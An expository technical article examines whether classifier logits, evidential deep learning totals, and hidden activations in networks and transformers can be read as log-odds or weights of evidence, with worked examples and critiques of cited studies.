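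Noise-contrastive estimation uses the same method to learn the probability density of the data. The developer generates artificial examples from a noise distribution p_n that has a known formula, and trains a network to tell real data from noise. With k noise examples for each real one, the best logit is log p(x) - log p_n(x) - log k. The last two terms are known, so the developer can recover log p(x). This works badly if the noise is easy to recognise, because the network can then separate the training examples perfectly, and its logits keep growing without measuring the ratio accurately.

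*Evidence Networks* (Jeffrey and Wandelt, 2023) applies the method to scientific models. To compare two models of the universe, a cosmologist needs the Bayes factor K, the ratio of the probabilities the models give to the observed data. A model usually has many unknown parameters, and calculating the probability it gives to the data means averaging over all their possible values, which may be impractical. Jeffrey and Wandelt instead simulate data from both models, drawing the parameters from their priors, and train a network to predict from the data, without the parameters, which model produced each dataset.

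One of their losses is exp(-f/2) when the data come from model 1 and exp(f/2) when they come from model 0, where f is the network's output. Let p_1 and p_0 be the posterior probabilities of the two models given a dataset. The average loss is

p_1 exp(-f/2) + p_0 exp(f/2)

Its slope is zero when exp(f) = p_1/p_0, so the best output is log K plus the log ratio of the models' shares of the training data. Their "logistic loss" is the cross-entropy of a sigmoid network written in terms of its logit, and it has the same best output. So when an ordinary classifier is trained on equal numbers of simulations from each model, its logit, the value before the sigmoid, already estimates log K.

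Very strong evidence is hard to represent as a probability. Log Bayes factors of 14 and 18 nats correspond to probabilities that differ by less than one in a million. Jeffrey and Wandelt recommend a loss that applies the exponential loss to f + f|f| instead of f, so that an output of 3 stands for 12 nats. They found that this loss kept the estimates accurate across many orders of magnitude. They used the method on data from the Dark Energy Survey to compare two models of how galaxies align with one another.

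The resulting Bayes factor depends on the priors used to draw the parameters, and compressing the data first can change it considerably. It also compares only the two models in the simulations, and both may be wrong. Turing's cipher calculation has the same weakness.

### The balance of evidence and its total

When the bottom of the letter was hidden, T was as probable as U and as probable as I, but for different reasons. The top bar gave 2.94 nats of evidence for T over U, and the missing middle line gave 2.94 nats for U over T. Neither observation gave any evidence between T and I. The log-odds are zero in both comparisons because they measure only the balance of the evidence.

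Denœux (2018), in *Logistic Regression, Neural Networks and Dempster-Shafer Theory*, separates the two cases with a theory of evidence in which some belief can remain uncommitted. In Dempster–Shafer theory, a piece of evidence that supports T to degree s assigns a share s of belief to T and leaves 1-s uncommitted between all the outcomes. Its weight is defined as

w = -log(1-s)

Independent pieces of evidence for the same outcome multiply the uncommitted shares, so their weights add up. This weight is not Good's weight of evidence, as Denœux warns, although the two are related. Suppose the weights for one of two outcomes total w₊ and the weights for the other total w₋. Dempster's rule for combining evidence discards the share of belief that is contradictory and rescales the rest. After a further conversion from shares of belief to probabilities, the probability of the first outcome is

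1 / (1 + exp(-(w₊ - w₋)))

This is the sigmoid, so the logit is the difference w₊ - w₋, while the total evidence is w₊ + w₋. The theory gives these results for the letters with the bottom hidden.

| Candidates | Weight for T | Weight for the other letter | Probability of T | Belief in T | Belief in the other letter | Uncommitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T or U | 2.94 | 2.94 | 0.5 | 0.486 | 0.486 | 0.027 |
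| T or I | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Denœux shows that any classifier with a sigmoid or softmax on its last layer can be read this way. In one example, a logistic regression uses a man's age and LDL cholesterol to estimate the probability that he has had a heart attack. Age above about 50 and cholesterol above about 6.9 each count as evidence for a heart attack. A young man with very high cholesterol gets a probability near 0.5 because the evidence conflicts. A man close to both thresholds also gets about 0.5, but because there is little evidence either way.

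Denœux also used the shares of belief to decide when the classifier should abstain. The classifier abstained on 42.2 per cent of the men and misclassified 12.0 per cent of all the men, compared with 31.4 per cent when it had to choose every time. Always choosing was therefore wrong for nearly half of the men on whom the classifier abstained. The comparison doesn't include a rule that abstains whenever the probability is near 0.5, so it doesn't show how much the extra information helped.

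Training does not determine the total weight of evidence in this reading. The classifier has one bias, and the analyst must divide it among the features. Adding 5 nats to one feature's contribution and subtracting 5 from another's leaves every output unchanged, but can raise the total by as much as 10 nats. With more than two classes, the weights are also undetermined, because adding the same amount to every class's logit leaves the output probabilities unchanged. Denœux chooses the division that gives the smallest sum of squared contributions over the training data. This convention is reasonable, but the total still depends partly on it.

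### Evidence as counts

Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir (2018), in *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty*, tried to make the network itself output the total. Their network gives each of K classes an amount of evidence e_k, which is zero or more. These amounts define a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over the possible sets of class probabilities. Its parameters and their sum are

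α_k = e_k + 1, S = α_1 + ... + α_K

The estimated probability of class k is α_k/S, and the uncertainty is K/S, which is 1 when there is no evidence. In their example with ten classes, 40 units of evidence for the first class and none for the others make S equal to 50. The first class then has a probability of 0.82, and the uncertainty is 0.2.

*A Comprehensive Survey on Evidential Deep Learning and Its Applications* (2024) distinguishes cases by whether one class dominates and whether the distribution is certain. The following amounts of evidence for three classes illustrate the four combinations.

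| Evidence | Class probabilities | Uncertainty K/S |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.00 |
| 100, 100, 100 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.01 |
| 3, 0, 0 | 0.67, 0.17, 0.17 | 0.50 |
| 199, 49, 49 | 0.67, 0.17, 0.17 | 0.01 |

Evidence of (0, 0, 0) means that the class probabilities could be almost anything. Evidence of (100, 100, 100) means that they are almost certainly close to one third each, as if someone had seen 300 similar cases divided equally among the classes. The first case has high epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge and should shrink with more data. The uncertainty in the second case is aleatoric, which means that more data would not remove it.

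The units here are counts, not nats. With two classes and no other evidence, one unit for the first class changes the odds from 1:1 to 2:1, which raises the log-odds by 0.69 nats. If both classes already have 100 units, the same unit raises the log-odds by only 0.01 nats.

Sensoy and colleagues trained the network with the squared error averaged over the Dirichlet distribution. If y_k is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and p_k is α_k/S, the loss for one example is

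Σ_k [(y_k - p_k)² + p_k(1-p_k)/(S+1)]

They added a penalty on evidence for the wrong classes. On handwritten digits, the network was about as accurate as an ordinary one (99.3 per cent against 99.4). As they rotated an image of a 1, an ordinary softmax network called it a 2 and later a 5, with high confidence, while the evidential network's uncertainty rose sharply after about 50 degrees. When the images showed letters instead of digits, the evidential network's class probabilities were also closer to equal than those of rival methods. That comparison used the entropy of the class probabilities, so it did not directly test whether K/S was a good measure of uncertainty.

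### What determines the learned total

The training examples carry labels but no record of how much evidence the network should report. Without the penalty, the network can always lower the loss above by reporting more evidence, even if it has seen no more photos. For the blurry photo that shows a shirt 60 per cent of the time, the last part of the loss is 0.48/(S+1) when the output is correct, which falls from 0.044 to 0.0005 as S rises from 10 to 1,000.

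*Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues, 2024) proves a general version of this result. If the loss is averaged over the Dirichlet distribution, one of the best solutions puts all the probability on a single set of class probabilities, as if the network had unlimited evidence. If the developer averages the class probabilities and then calculates the loss, only the ratios between the Dirichlet parameters matter, so parameters of (4, 1, 1) and (400, 100, 100) have the same loss.

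Jürgens and colleagues tested this on artificial data whose real uncertainty they could measure. They drew 100 training sets from the same source, trained an ordinary network on each, and recorded how much the predictions varied. The evidential networks failed to reproduce this variation, especially where there were no training data. With an averaged loss and no penalty, the evidential networks' parameters were still growing after 15,000 passes through the data. With the loss calculated after averaging, 40 training runs on the same data gave widely different totals. A penalty reduced both problems, but its strength then set what they call an "uncertainty budget" for the training data.

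Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, calculated the total exactly for several popular losses based on the logarithm. If η_k is the true probability of class k and λ is the strength of the penalty, the best parameters are

α_k = 1 + η_k/λ

With λ at 0.01, the blurry photo should get parameters of 61 and 41, and a photo that certainly shows a shirt should get 101 and 1. The total is 102 in both cases, whether the network trained on a thousand photos or a million. In the paper's experiments on real images, the measured epistemic uncertainty stayed almost constant as the training set grew, although accuracy improved. This is strong evidence against the view that the total measures the amount of data behind a prediction.

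The total may still help to rank inputs. Jürgens and colleagues point out that detecting unfamiliar inputs only requires uncertainty to be higher for them than for familiar ones, which may explain why evidential methods often do well at this task. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026) takes a similar position and uses the method as a heuristic, with early stopping and a penalty to keep the distribution from collapsing to a point. The software library *probly* (2026) still treats K/S as epistemic uncertainty.

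Low totals also hinder training. *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (2025) shows that the gradient vanishes when the network assigns no evidence to an example, so the network can't learn from some of the examples that most need correction. The paper proposes adding a term to the loss to restore the gradient.

Shen and colleagues trace the main problem to using a single trained network, which can't show how much its predictions would vary with different training data. They trained several networks on random subsets of the data, then trained one evidential network to reproduce the spread of those networks' predictions. The evidential network's epistemic uncertainty did depend on the amount of data. It was also among the best at detecting unfamiliar images, but training several networks required more computation.

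### Softmax as a special case

*Plug-in Losses for Evidential Deep Learning* (Hayta, Laus and colleagues, 2026) proves that a softmax network is a special case of a simplified evidential classifier. If α_k is exp(z_k), without the added 1, then α_k/S is the softmax probability. *Uncertainty Estimation by Fisher Information-based Evidential Deep Learning* (2023) had already noted that softmax networks can be seen as predicting the mean of a Dirichlet distribution.

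This does not turn the exponentials of ordinary logits into counts of evidence, because adding 3 to every logit multiplies all the exponentials by about 20 and leaves the probabilities and the cross-entropy unchanged. Without the added 1, K/S can also exceed 1. For three logits of -2, it is about 7.4.

Hayta and colleagues tested how well the total identifies networks' mistakes in classifying recordings of 30 spoken words. They withheld the most uncertain answers until 99.9 per cent of those remaining were correct. The table shows the correct answers that remained, as a percentage of all recordings, when they ranked answers by entropy or by K/S. For the two softmax networks, they added 1 to each exponential before calculating K/S.

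| Network | Ranked by entropy | Ranked by K/S |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax with cross-entropy | 88.4 | 62.0 |
| Softmax with a penalty on wrong evidence | 84.5 | 80.4 |
| Evidential, without the penalty | 75.6 | 47.1 |
| Evidential, with the penalty | 81.6 | 81.6 |

Averaging the loss over a Dirichlet distribution made the total useful only when the penalty was added, which fits the finding that the penalty largely determines the total. The entropy of an ordinary softmax network still gave the best result. Results without the penalty varied considerably between training runs, and the test covered only familiar kinds of recording, where a measure of missing knowledge adds the least.

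### High confidence far from the training data

A network can report very strong evidence for one class when the input resembles none of them. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, studied networks with ReLU units, which return their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Such a network divides the space of inputs into regions and computes a linear function in each. Moving away from the origin in a fixed direction eventually leads into a region that has no end, where each logit changes at a constant rate. At distance t, the gap between two logits is then

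z_1 - z_2 = (a_1 - a_2)t + (b_1 - b_2)

Unless the top two logits change at exactly the same rate, the gap between them grows without limit and the softmax probability of one class approaches 1. If the gap grows by 0.1 nats per unit of distance, moving 100 units further adds 10 nats, even though the network has seen no data there.

*A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) notes that pixel values have a limited range, so confidence on an image can't become arbitrarily high in this way. It can still be far too high. Hein and colleagues propose training the network to give low confidence on images far from the data, including whichever image near each of these makes the network most confident. This greatly reduced the false confidence and left the error on the original task about the same.

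Extreme log-odds can be correct even when the input almost certainly belongs to neither class. In Xie's easiest task, with classes centred on 0 and 3, the exact log-odds at x = 20 are -55.5 nats, which is overwhelming evidence for the second class over the first. But 20 is 17 standard deviations from the centre of the second class, so a faulty measurement or a third class would explain it better than either class.

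McClelland's construction can allow for this by adding a hypothesis for other causes. Suppose 10 per cent of the patterns are random marks, in which each stroke appears half the time, and the rest are split equally among T, U and I. The posterior for T then falls from 0.905 to 0.49 for the pattern with only a top bar, but only from 0.95 to 0.91 for a perfect T.

The energy score is an attempt to detect unfamiliar inputs without an extra class. It uses the total that the softmax divides by:

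E(x) = -log Σ_i exp(z_i)

In McClelland's original construction with three letters, this sum is the overall probability of the observed strokes, so high energy means an unusual pattern. The sum is 0.301 for a perfect T and 0.017 for the pattern with only a top bar, which gives energies of 1.20 and 4.10. The second pattern is 18 times rarer, but the posterior for T only falls from 0.95 to 0.905.

Ordinary training doesn't give the energy this meaning, because cross-entropy doesn't constrain the sum. If a ReLU network's largest logit keeps rising as an input moves away from the training data, the energy keeps falling and the input looks more and more familiar. Liu and colleagues, whose method Shen and colleagues describe, therefore add a second loss. It pushes the energy of familiar inputs below one threshold and the energy of a set of unfamiliar inputs above another.

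Shen and colleagues found that evidential deep learning works in almost the same way. The sum of the Dirichlet parameters replaces the sum of exponentials, and the penalty strength λ sets the target for familiar inputs. With ten classes and λ at 0.001, the target energies are about -6.9 for familiar inputs and -2.3 for unfamiliar ones. The developer's settings determine this gap of 4.6 nats, so an energy difference of that size can separate the two groups without being the log of the ratio of two inputs' probabilities.

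## Whether hidden activations carry log-odds or posteriors

Hidden units are the units between a network's inputs and its outputs. In two older kinds of network, a hidden unit is a random variable that is either on or off, so the probability that it is on has an exact meaning. But a hidden unit in an ordinary network only computes a number from the input, and the loss doesn't tie that number to any event.

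### Hidden units as random variables

A Boltzmann machine, a design from the 1980s, consists of units s_i that take the value 0 or 1. Each pair of units has a weight w_ij, and each unit has a bias b_i. The probability of a complete pattern of values is

P(s) = exp(Σ_i b_i s_i + Σ_{i<j} w_ij s_i s_j) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities of all patterns add up to one. If two patterns differ only in unit i, dividing one probability by the other cancels every term without s_i, which leaves

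log [P(s_i = 1 | all other units) / P(s_i = 0 | all other units)] = b_i + Σ_j w_ij s_j

In a Boltzmann machine, the total input to a unit is exactly the log-odds that it is on, given the values of all the other units. In a restricted Boltzmann machine, hidden units have no weights between them, so each depends only on the visible units, which represent the data. A single calculation therefore gives each hidden unit's exact posterior.

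Suppose a hidden unit has a bias of -2 and a weight of 2 to each of two visible units, whose own biases are zero. If both visible units are on, the log-odds that the hidden unit is on are 2, which is a probability of 0.88. If only one visible unit is on, the log-odds are 0, and if neither is, they are -2.

Even here, each weight is a difference between two weights of evidence, not a weight of evidence itself. A visible unit provides 0.57 nats of evidence that the hidden unit is on if the visible unit is on, and -1.43 nats if it is off, which gives a weight of 2. The bias isn't the prior log-odds either, which are 0.87 because the hidden unit is on in 70 per cent of all patterns. McClelland's letter network avoided this mismatch by giving "absent" its own input unit.

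In a sigmoid belief network, connections run from causes to effects. Each unit is on with a probability equal to the sigmoid of its bias plus the weighted sum of its causes. A hidden unit's input therefore gives its probability before its effects are observed, and the posterior is harder to calculate. Suppose two causes each occur 10 per cent of the time, and an effect has a bias of -4 and a weight of 6 from each cause. When the effect occurs, each cause has a posterior of 0.49. Learning that one cause is present lowers the other's posterior to 0.11, because the first cause already explains the effect. The exact calculation generally has to consider every combination of hidden units, and 30 units have over a billion.

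These probabilities are exact for events inside the model, but "unit 12 is on" need not correspond to anything in the world, such as a wheel in a photo.

### Why an activation has no fixed unit

Consider a ReLU unit with the activation a = max(0, w·x + b), which the next layer multiplies by a weight v. If c is any positive number, then

(v/c) × max(0, c(w·x + b)) = v × max(0, w·x + b)

The network's outputs therefore stay the same for every input if we multiply the unit's incoming weights and bias by c and divide its outgoing weights by c. If c is 10, an activation of 2 becomes 20. Read as log-odds, these two activations would mean probabilities of 0.88 and 0.999999998, but both networks have the same cross-entropy. The product va of outgoing weight and activation does not change, so a unit's contribution to the next layer can have a fixed scale even though its activation does not.

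Weight decay favours the value of c at which the sum of the squared incoming weights equals the sum of the squared outgoing weights, but this has nothing to do with evidence.

Many current language models use gated units, which pass one weighted sum of the input, the gate, through a smooth function similar to ReLU and multiply the result by a second weighted sum. Flipping the signs of the second sum and the unit's outgoing weights leaves the outputs unchanged, so even the sign of an activation doesn't show whether it counts for or against a feature.

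### Logic with log-odds

Early networks applied a sigmoid activation function to each hidden unit's weighted sum, on the idea that the sum was the log-odds that the input had some feature. Developers largely abandoned hidden sigmoids because their slope approaches zero for large inputs, which stops early layers from learning. Lowe, Earle and colleagues kept the log-odds interpretation in *Logical Activation Functions* (2022) and designed new activation functions to fit it.

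Suppose x and y are the log-odds of two features, X and Y, given the input. If the features are independent given the input, the probability p that both are present is the product of two sigmoids, so

1/p = (1 + exp(-x))(1 + exp(-y))

Subtracting 1 gives the odds against, and taking minus the logarithm gives the log-odds of "X and Y":

AND(x, y) = -log [exp(-x) + exp(-y) + exp(-x-y)]

Exponentials and logarithms are slow to compute, so Lowe and colleagues use an approximation that keeps only the largest of the three exponentials. It returns x + y when x and y are both negative, and the smaller of the two otherwise. The error is greatest when x and y are both 0. The approximation then gives 0, but the correct value is -1.10, the log-odds of the one-in-four chance that two independent events with even chances both occur.

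"X or Y" is false only when X and Y are both false, so OR(x, y) is -AND(-x, -y). The third function, XNOR, gives the log-odds that X and Y are both present or both absent. The table shows the exact results, with log-odds in brackets, alongside the sum of the two log-odds.

| X and Y | AND | OR | XNOR | Sum of log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.81 (1.45) | 0.99 (4.60) | 0.82 (1.52) | 0.988 (4.39) |
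| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.09 (-2.31) | 0.91 (2.31) | 0.18 (-1.52) | 0.5 (0) |
| 0.1 and 0.1 | 0.01 (-4.60) | 0.19 (-1.45) | 0.82 (1.52) | 0.012 (-4.39) |

Adding two log-odds is correct when they come from independent evidence about the same event and the prior odds are even. The logical functions instead combine two different events.

The appendix to *Logical Activation Functions* also treats an ordinary layer's weighted sum as Bayes' rule, with the bias as the prior and each weighted input as a piece of evidence. This can be exact when the inputs record observations, as in McClelland's network. It is not exact when the inputs are log-odds of features that are themselves uncertain. Suppose 90 per cent of photos of cars show a wheel, and 10 per cent of other photos do. Seeing a wheel for certain then provides 2.20 nats of evidence for a car. If a lower layer has found evidence for a wheel with a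 Bayes factor of λ, the Bayes factor for a car is

(0.9λ + 0.1) / (0.1λ + 0.9)

Four nats of evidence for a wheel provide 2.05 nats for a car, and eight nats provide only 2.19. In a weighted sum, eight nats would contribute twice as much as four.

### The objection to ReLU

Lowe and colleagues object that if activations are log-odds, a ReLU unit discards all evidence that a feature is absent. Log-odds of -5 and -0.5 mean probabilities of 0.007 and 0.38, but ReLU turns both into 0, which would mean a probability of 0.5. Their approximate OR function takes two log-odds as inputs and becomes ReLU when one of them is 0. A ReLU unit therefore returns roughly the log-odds that either the feature is present or a fair coin lands heads.

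Turing's check, that the average Bayes factor for a false hypothesis is 1, strengthens the objection. If an activation a is never negative, exp(a) is never below 1, so its average over inputs without the feature is above 1 if the unit is active on any of them. Such an activation cannot be a weight of evidence as it stands. The objection applies to reading single ReLU activations as log-odds but doesn't rule out log-odds in ReLU networks, because the next layer can rescale the activation and subtract a constant, or a second unit can carry the evidence against the feature.

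### How the logical functions performed

Lowe and colleagues first tested a task that suits XNOR. The network received four numbers and had to report whether an even or odd number of them were positive. With hidden layers of four and two units, a ReLU network classified 60 per cent of cases correctly and an XNOR network 100 per cent. Larger ReLU networks did better. On a related task, ReLU needed 256 units in each hidden layer to match an XNOR network with eight. These results show that XNOR is efficient for such problems, but not what ordinary hidden units represent.

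The AND formula assumes independence. Lowe and colleagues tested this assumption on networks that distinguish real excerpts of Bach chorales from altered ones, by measuring the cosine similarity between the incoming weights of pairs of hidden units. Similarities between random pairs clustered around zero, which they took as reasonably consistent with independence. Units that fed the same OR function had opposing weights, while pairs that fed an XNOR function had weights that were more similar or more opposed than those of random pairs. They conclude that the networks broke the assumption because doing so improved performance.

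The test is weak evidence either way. Each excerpt has 592 input values, and random lists of 592 weights have similarities of only about 0.04, so an untrained network would pass too. The formula also requires X and Y to be independent given the input, but the test concerns how the scores vary together across inputs. For example, scores for "wheel" and "headlight" rise and fall together because both depend on whether the photo shows a car. The AND formula can still be exact if, for each photo, the remaining uncertainty about the wheel is unrelated to the uncertainty about the headlight.

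The image results were mixed. On handwritten digits, XNOR networks were slightly more accurate than ReLU networks with about four million parameters (98.8 per cent against 98.6), but much less accurate with 16,000 (91.9 against 96.6). In a 50-layer network for small photos, OR did better than ReLU at most sizes, but so did taking the larger of two inputs. XNOR alone did badly.

Lowe and colleagues also trained small classifiers on the features of a fixed image network. Their approximate functions beat ReLU on all seven datasets, but the exact versions often did worse than the approximations. On a dataset of car models, exact XNOR reached 1.3 per cent accuracy, compared with 31.0 per cent for ReLU. Multiplying the exact XNOR outputs by about 2.7, to give them a standard spread, raised accuracy to 39.5 per cent, but the rescaled outputs are no longer the log-odds in the derivation. The benefit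 therefore seems to come at least partly from the shape of the functions and from easier training, not from correct probabilities.

### Whether a unit tracks one thing

A hidden activation can be the log-odds of an event only if it tracks some event. In 2023 this looked doubtful for single neurons, the hidden units in a transformer's feed-forward layers. That year, in *Towards Monosemanticity*, a team at Anthropic rated how well people could interpret the neurons of a small one-layer language model. The median neuron scored 0 out of 14, as Cammarata (2026) recalls in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*.

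The Anthropic team therefore trained a second network to rewrite the model's activations as combinations of a few features from a much larger set. One feature responded to Arabic script. To check it, the team compared its activation with a log-likelihood ratio:

log [P(text | Arabic script) / P(text)]

The feature's strong activations coincided with high ratios, which is good evidence that it tracked Arabic script. By Bayes' rule, this ratio equals log(posterior probability of Arabic script / base rate of Arabic script). If one token in 1,000 is Arabic, the ratio can't exceed log 1,000, or 6.91 nats, while a weight of evidence, whose denominator is P(text | not Arabic script), has no upper limit. A correlation between activation and ratio also doesn't determine the scale of the activations, because tripling every activation would not change the correlation.

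More recent work has found single neurons much easier to interpret. Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90 per cent of poles had one main job, about 7 per cent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent were not yet understood. Cammarata warns that these figures depend on how the analyst defines one job and whether they include weak activations. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), Chris Potts of Stanford University dismissed Cammarata's essay as little more than a hunch.

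Weak activations are a problem for the log-odds reading. One neuron responds strongly to text about the Titanic and weakly to text about other voyages or steam engines. If its activation were the log-odds that the text is about the Titanic, a weak activation would mean there is some chance that it is. But a passage can clearly be about another steamship and still activate the neuron weakly. The weak activation seems to reflect how similar the subject is to the Titanic rather than uncertainty about what the subject is.

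*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested how much weak activations matter in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that sends each token to a few of its many feed-forward blocks. Setting the weakest 92.2 per cent of these blocks' activations to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9 per cent. This fits the view that activations are contributions to a sum, since a contribution near zero hardly changes the total. It fits the view that they are posterior log-odds less well, because zero would then mean an even chance that the feature is present, and moving a value of 0.5 or -0.5 to zero would noticeably change that probability.

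Tigges and colleagues also wrote short descriptions of neurons, which another model used to predict with 95 per cent accuracy whether a neuron would fire on a passage, compared with random text. They acknowledge that some neurons serve several unrelated functions. Such predictions are not enough to treat a neuron's firing as evidence for a feature, because the strength of that evidence also depends on how often the neuron fires when the feature is absent. A neuron that fires on 90 per cent of passages about the Titanic provides 6.8 nats of evidence for that topic if it fires on one in 1,000 other passages, but only 2.2 nats if it fires on one in ten.

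The measurements of weak activations came from a single model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated them on 23 models, allowing the same 2.9 per cent increase in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that the model had to keep fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. The number it had to keep per token still rose about twentyfold, so explaining one prediction in a large model involves many more neurons.

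Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, studied both what makes a neuron fire and what it contributes to the output. A neuron adds one fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the residual stream. In Anthropic-supported work on open models, they found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent of sampled cases or fewer.

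One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes the token "John" both in text about John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and in text about the author of the fourth Gospel. These texts have little in common, so it is hard to name a feature of the input whose log-odds the neuron could carry. It could instead carry the log-odds of an output event, that the next token is "John". The neuron promotes "John" only when its activation is negative, which adds the reverse of its fixed vector, so the sign of the activation alone would be misleading.

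Even when a neuron tracks a recognisable property of the text, its activation may be only part of the available evidence about that property. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap used single neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

### How beliefs about a changing state should move

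For real text, nobody knows the correct posterior for whatever a neuron tracks. Researchers can calculate it if they generate the training data from a process with hidden states, known as a hidden Markov model.

Suppose a machine is always in state A or state B. At each step it emits a signal with probability 0.8 in state A and 0.2 in state B, and then stays in its state with probability 0.9 or switches with probability 0.1. An observer sees the signals but not the states, and initially gives A a probability of 0.5. A signal is four times as likely in A as in B, so it adds log 4 = 1.39 nats and raises the probability to 0.8. The machine may then switch, so the probability that it is in A at the next step is

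0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

The table continues the calculation through a second signal.

| Event | Probability of A | Log-odds | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.5 | 0 | |
| Signal | 0.8 | 1.39 | +1.39 |
| Possible switch | 0.74 | 1.05 | -0.34 |
| Signal | 0.919 | 2.43 | +1.39 |
| Possible switch | 0.835 | 1.62 | -0.81 |

Both signals add the same amount to the log-odds, but the two possible switches subtract different amounts. A possible switch changes a probability p to 0.1 + 0.8p. This is a simple change to the probability, but it doesn't shift the log-odds by a fixed amount. For example, it lowers log-odds of 4.60 (a probability of 0.99) by 2.48 nats. As with the wheel and the car, this happens because evidence about one variable adds up, but passing it to a related variable weakens it by an amount that depends on its strength.

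A network that tracked the state by adding 1.39 for each signal and subtracting 1.39 for each silence would therefore become overconfident. After ten signals in a row, its log-odds would be 13.9. The correct log-odds never exceed 3.3, because a signal becomes weaker evidence about the current state as it ages.

### Activations compared with a known posterior

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained small transformers to predict the next token of sequences from such processes. They write the observer's probabilities over the hidden states as a row vector η, called a belief state. A matrix T^(x) holds the probability of each combination of emitting token x and moving from one state to another. The new belief state is

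η' = ηT^(x) / (ηT^(x)1)

where **1** is a column of ones, so the denominator is the total that makes the new probabilities add up to one. For a signal in the two-state example, the rows of the matrix are (0.72, 0.08) and (0.02, 0.18). Multiplying (0.5, 0.5) by it gives (0.37, 0.13), and dividing by the total of 0.5 gives (0.74, 0.26). The formula combines the evidence and the possible switch in one step.

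The training used only tokens, never the hidden states. Afterwards, Shai and colleagues calculated the correct belief state for every input sequence and used linear regression to predict it from the residual stream:

b ≈ Wa + c

Here a is the vector of activations, b is the belief state, and W and c are fitted. In one process with three hidden states and three tokens, the possible belief states form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller scales. The regression recovered this pattern from the 64 numbers in the transformer's final residual stream.

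Shai and colleagues ran several controls to check whether a flexible regression could produce the fractal from unrelated activations. The pattern emerged gradually during training, and the regression error fell as the transformer's predictions improved. A regression fitted to 20 per cent of the data worked about as well on the other 80 per cent. When they shuffled the belief states among the inputs, the regression placed every point near the centre and the fractal disappeared. These results are strong evidence that the activations contained the posterior for each sequence.

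A second process emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Before either random bit, the next token is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so some different belief states lead to the same prediction, but the observer still needs to distinguish them to predict later tokens. This process has 36 belief states, and the transformer's activations distinguished them. Distances between the belief states estimated from the activations closely matched the distances between the correct ones, with an R² (the share of variation that a straight-line fit explains) of 0.95. They matched the distances between next-token probabilities much less closely, with an R² of 0.31.

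For this process, the regression succeeded only when Shai and colleagues combined the residual-stream activations from all layers. The final layer can discard distinctions that don't affect the next token, so an analyst who looked only there could wrongly conclude that the network never represented the posterior.

The four questions have clear answers for the probabilities in these experiments. The event is that the process is in a given state, the information is the sequence so far, and the cases are sequences from that process. The probabilities are the posterior of an ideal observer who knows the process. The analyst supplies the W and c that convert the activations into this posterior, so the experiments do not show that any single activation is a probability.

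The fit supports reading the activations as posteriors more directly than as log-odds, because the regression predicted probabilities. But it may not rule out log-odds. In the two-state example, the probability of A after each possible switch stays between 0.13 and 0.87. Over that range, the log-odds differ from a linear function of the probability by less than 0.2 nats, so activations that fitted one well would also fit the other fairly well. A process that lets the observer become almost certain would distinguish the two readings better.

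These transformers learned processes with three to five hidden states and two or three tokens. A realistic model of language would have far more states than the residual stream has dimensions, so Shai and colleagues expect any similar representation to be compressed. They didn't test whether the transformers use the belief states to perform Bayesian updates. Reading a quantity from activations doesn't prove that the network uses it, as a later section explains.

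### Weights built for exact inference

Another approach is to choose a transformer's weights so that each internal number has a known meaning. In *Transformers are Bayesian Networks*, Coppola (2026) does this for belief propagation, which calculates posteriors when many uncertain variables affect one another. Each variable combines messages from its neighbours. For variables with two values, combining independent messages means adding their log-odds. If the connections contain no loops, repeating this until information has crossed the whole network of variables gives exact posteriors. The two-state machine is a simple case, since its hidden states form a chain.

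In Coppola's construction, each variable or connection has its own token. Two attention heads copy the beliefs of two neighbours, m_0 and m_1, into the token's residual stream. The feed-forward layer then computes

new belief = sigmoid(logit(m_0) + logit(m_1))

where logit(m) is the log-odds of m. Coppola proved with a computer-checked proof that suitable weights make each pass of the transformer one round of belief propagation.

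The residual stream holds beliefs as probabilities, so the feed-forward layer must convert them into log-odds before adding them. Coppola's general formula for a sigmoid feed-forward layer contains weighted sums and sigmoids, but no such conversion. Because log-odds are unbounded and sigmoid outputs are bounded, a layer of fixed size can approximate the conversion but can't perform it exactly for every belief. Storing log-odds in the residual stream would make the addition exact, but passing messages between related variables would then be difficult.

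Coppola also describes attention as a logical AND and the feed-forward layer as an OR. In the paper's example, Jack likes Jill with probability 0.8, Jill likes Jack with probability 0.4, and the layer estimates whether they date. The formula gives 0.73. If the two events were independent, the answer would be 0.32 if dating required both and 0.88 if either were enough. The value of 0.73 is right only if the two inputs are independent evidence about the same proposition, starting from even odds.

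The paper's broadest theorem states that every sigmoid transformer, whatever its weights, performs weighted belief propagation on an implicit graph. Coppola calls the proof "definitional" because it constructs the graph from the transformer's own calculations. Even a transformer with random weights therefore has such a graph. The theorem doesn't establish what the graph's variables represent, or that their values match the frequencies of any events outside the graph.

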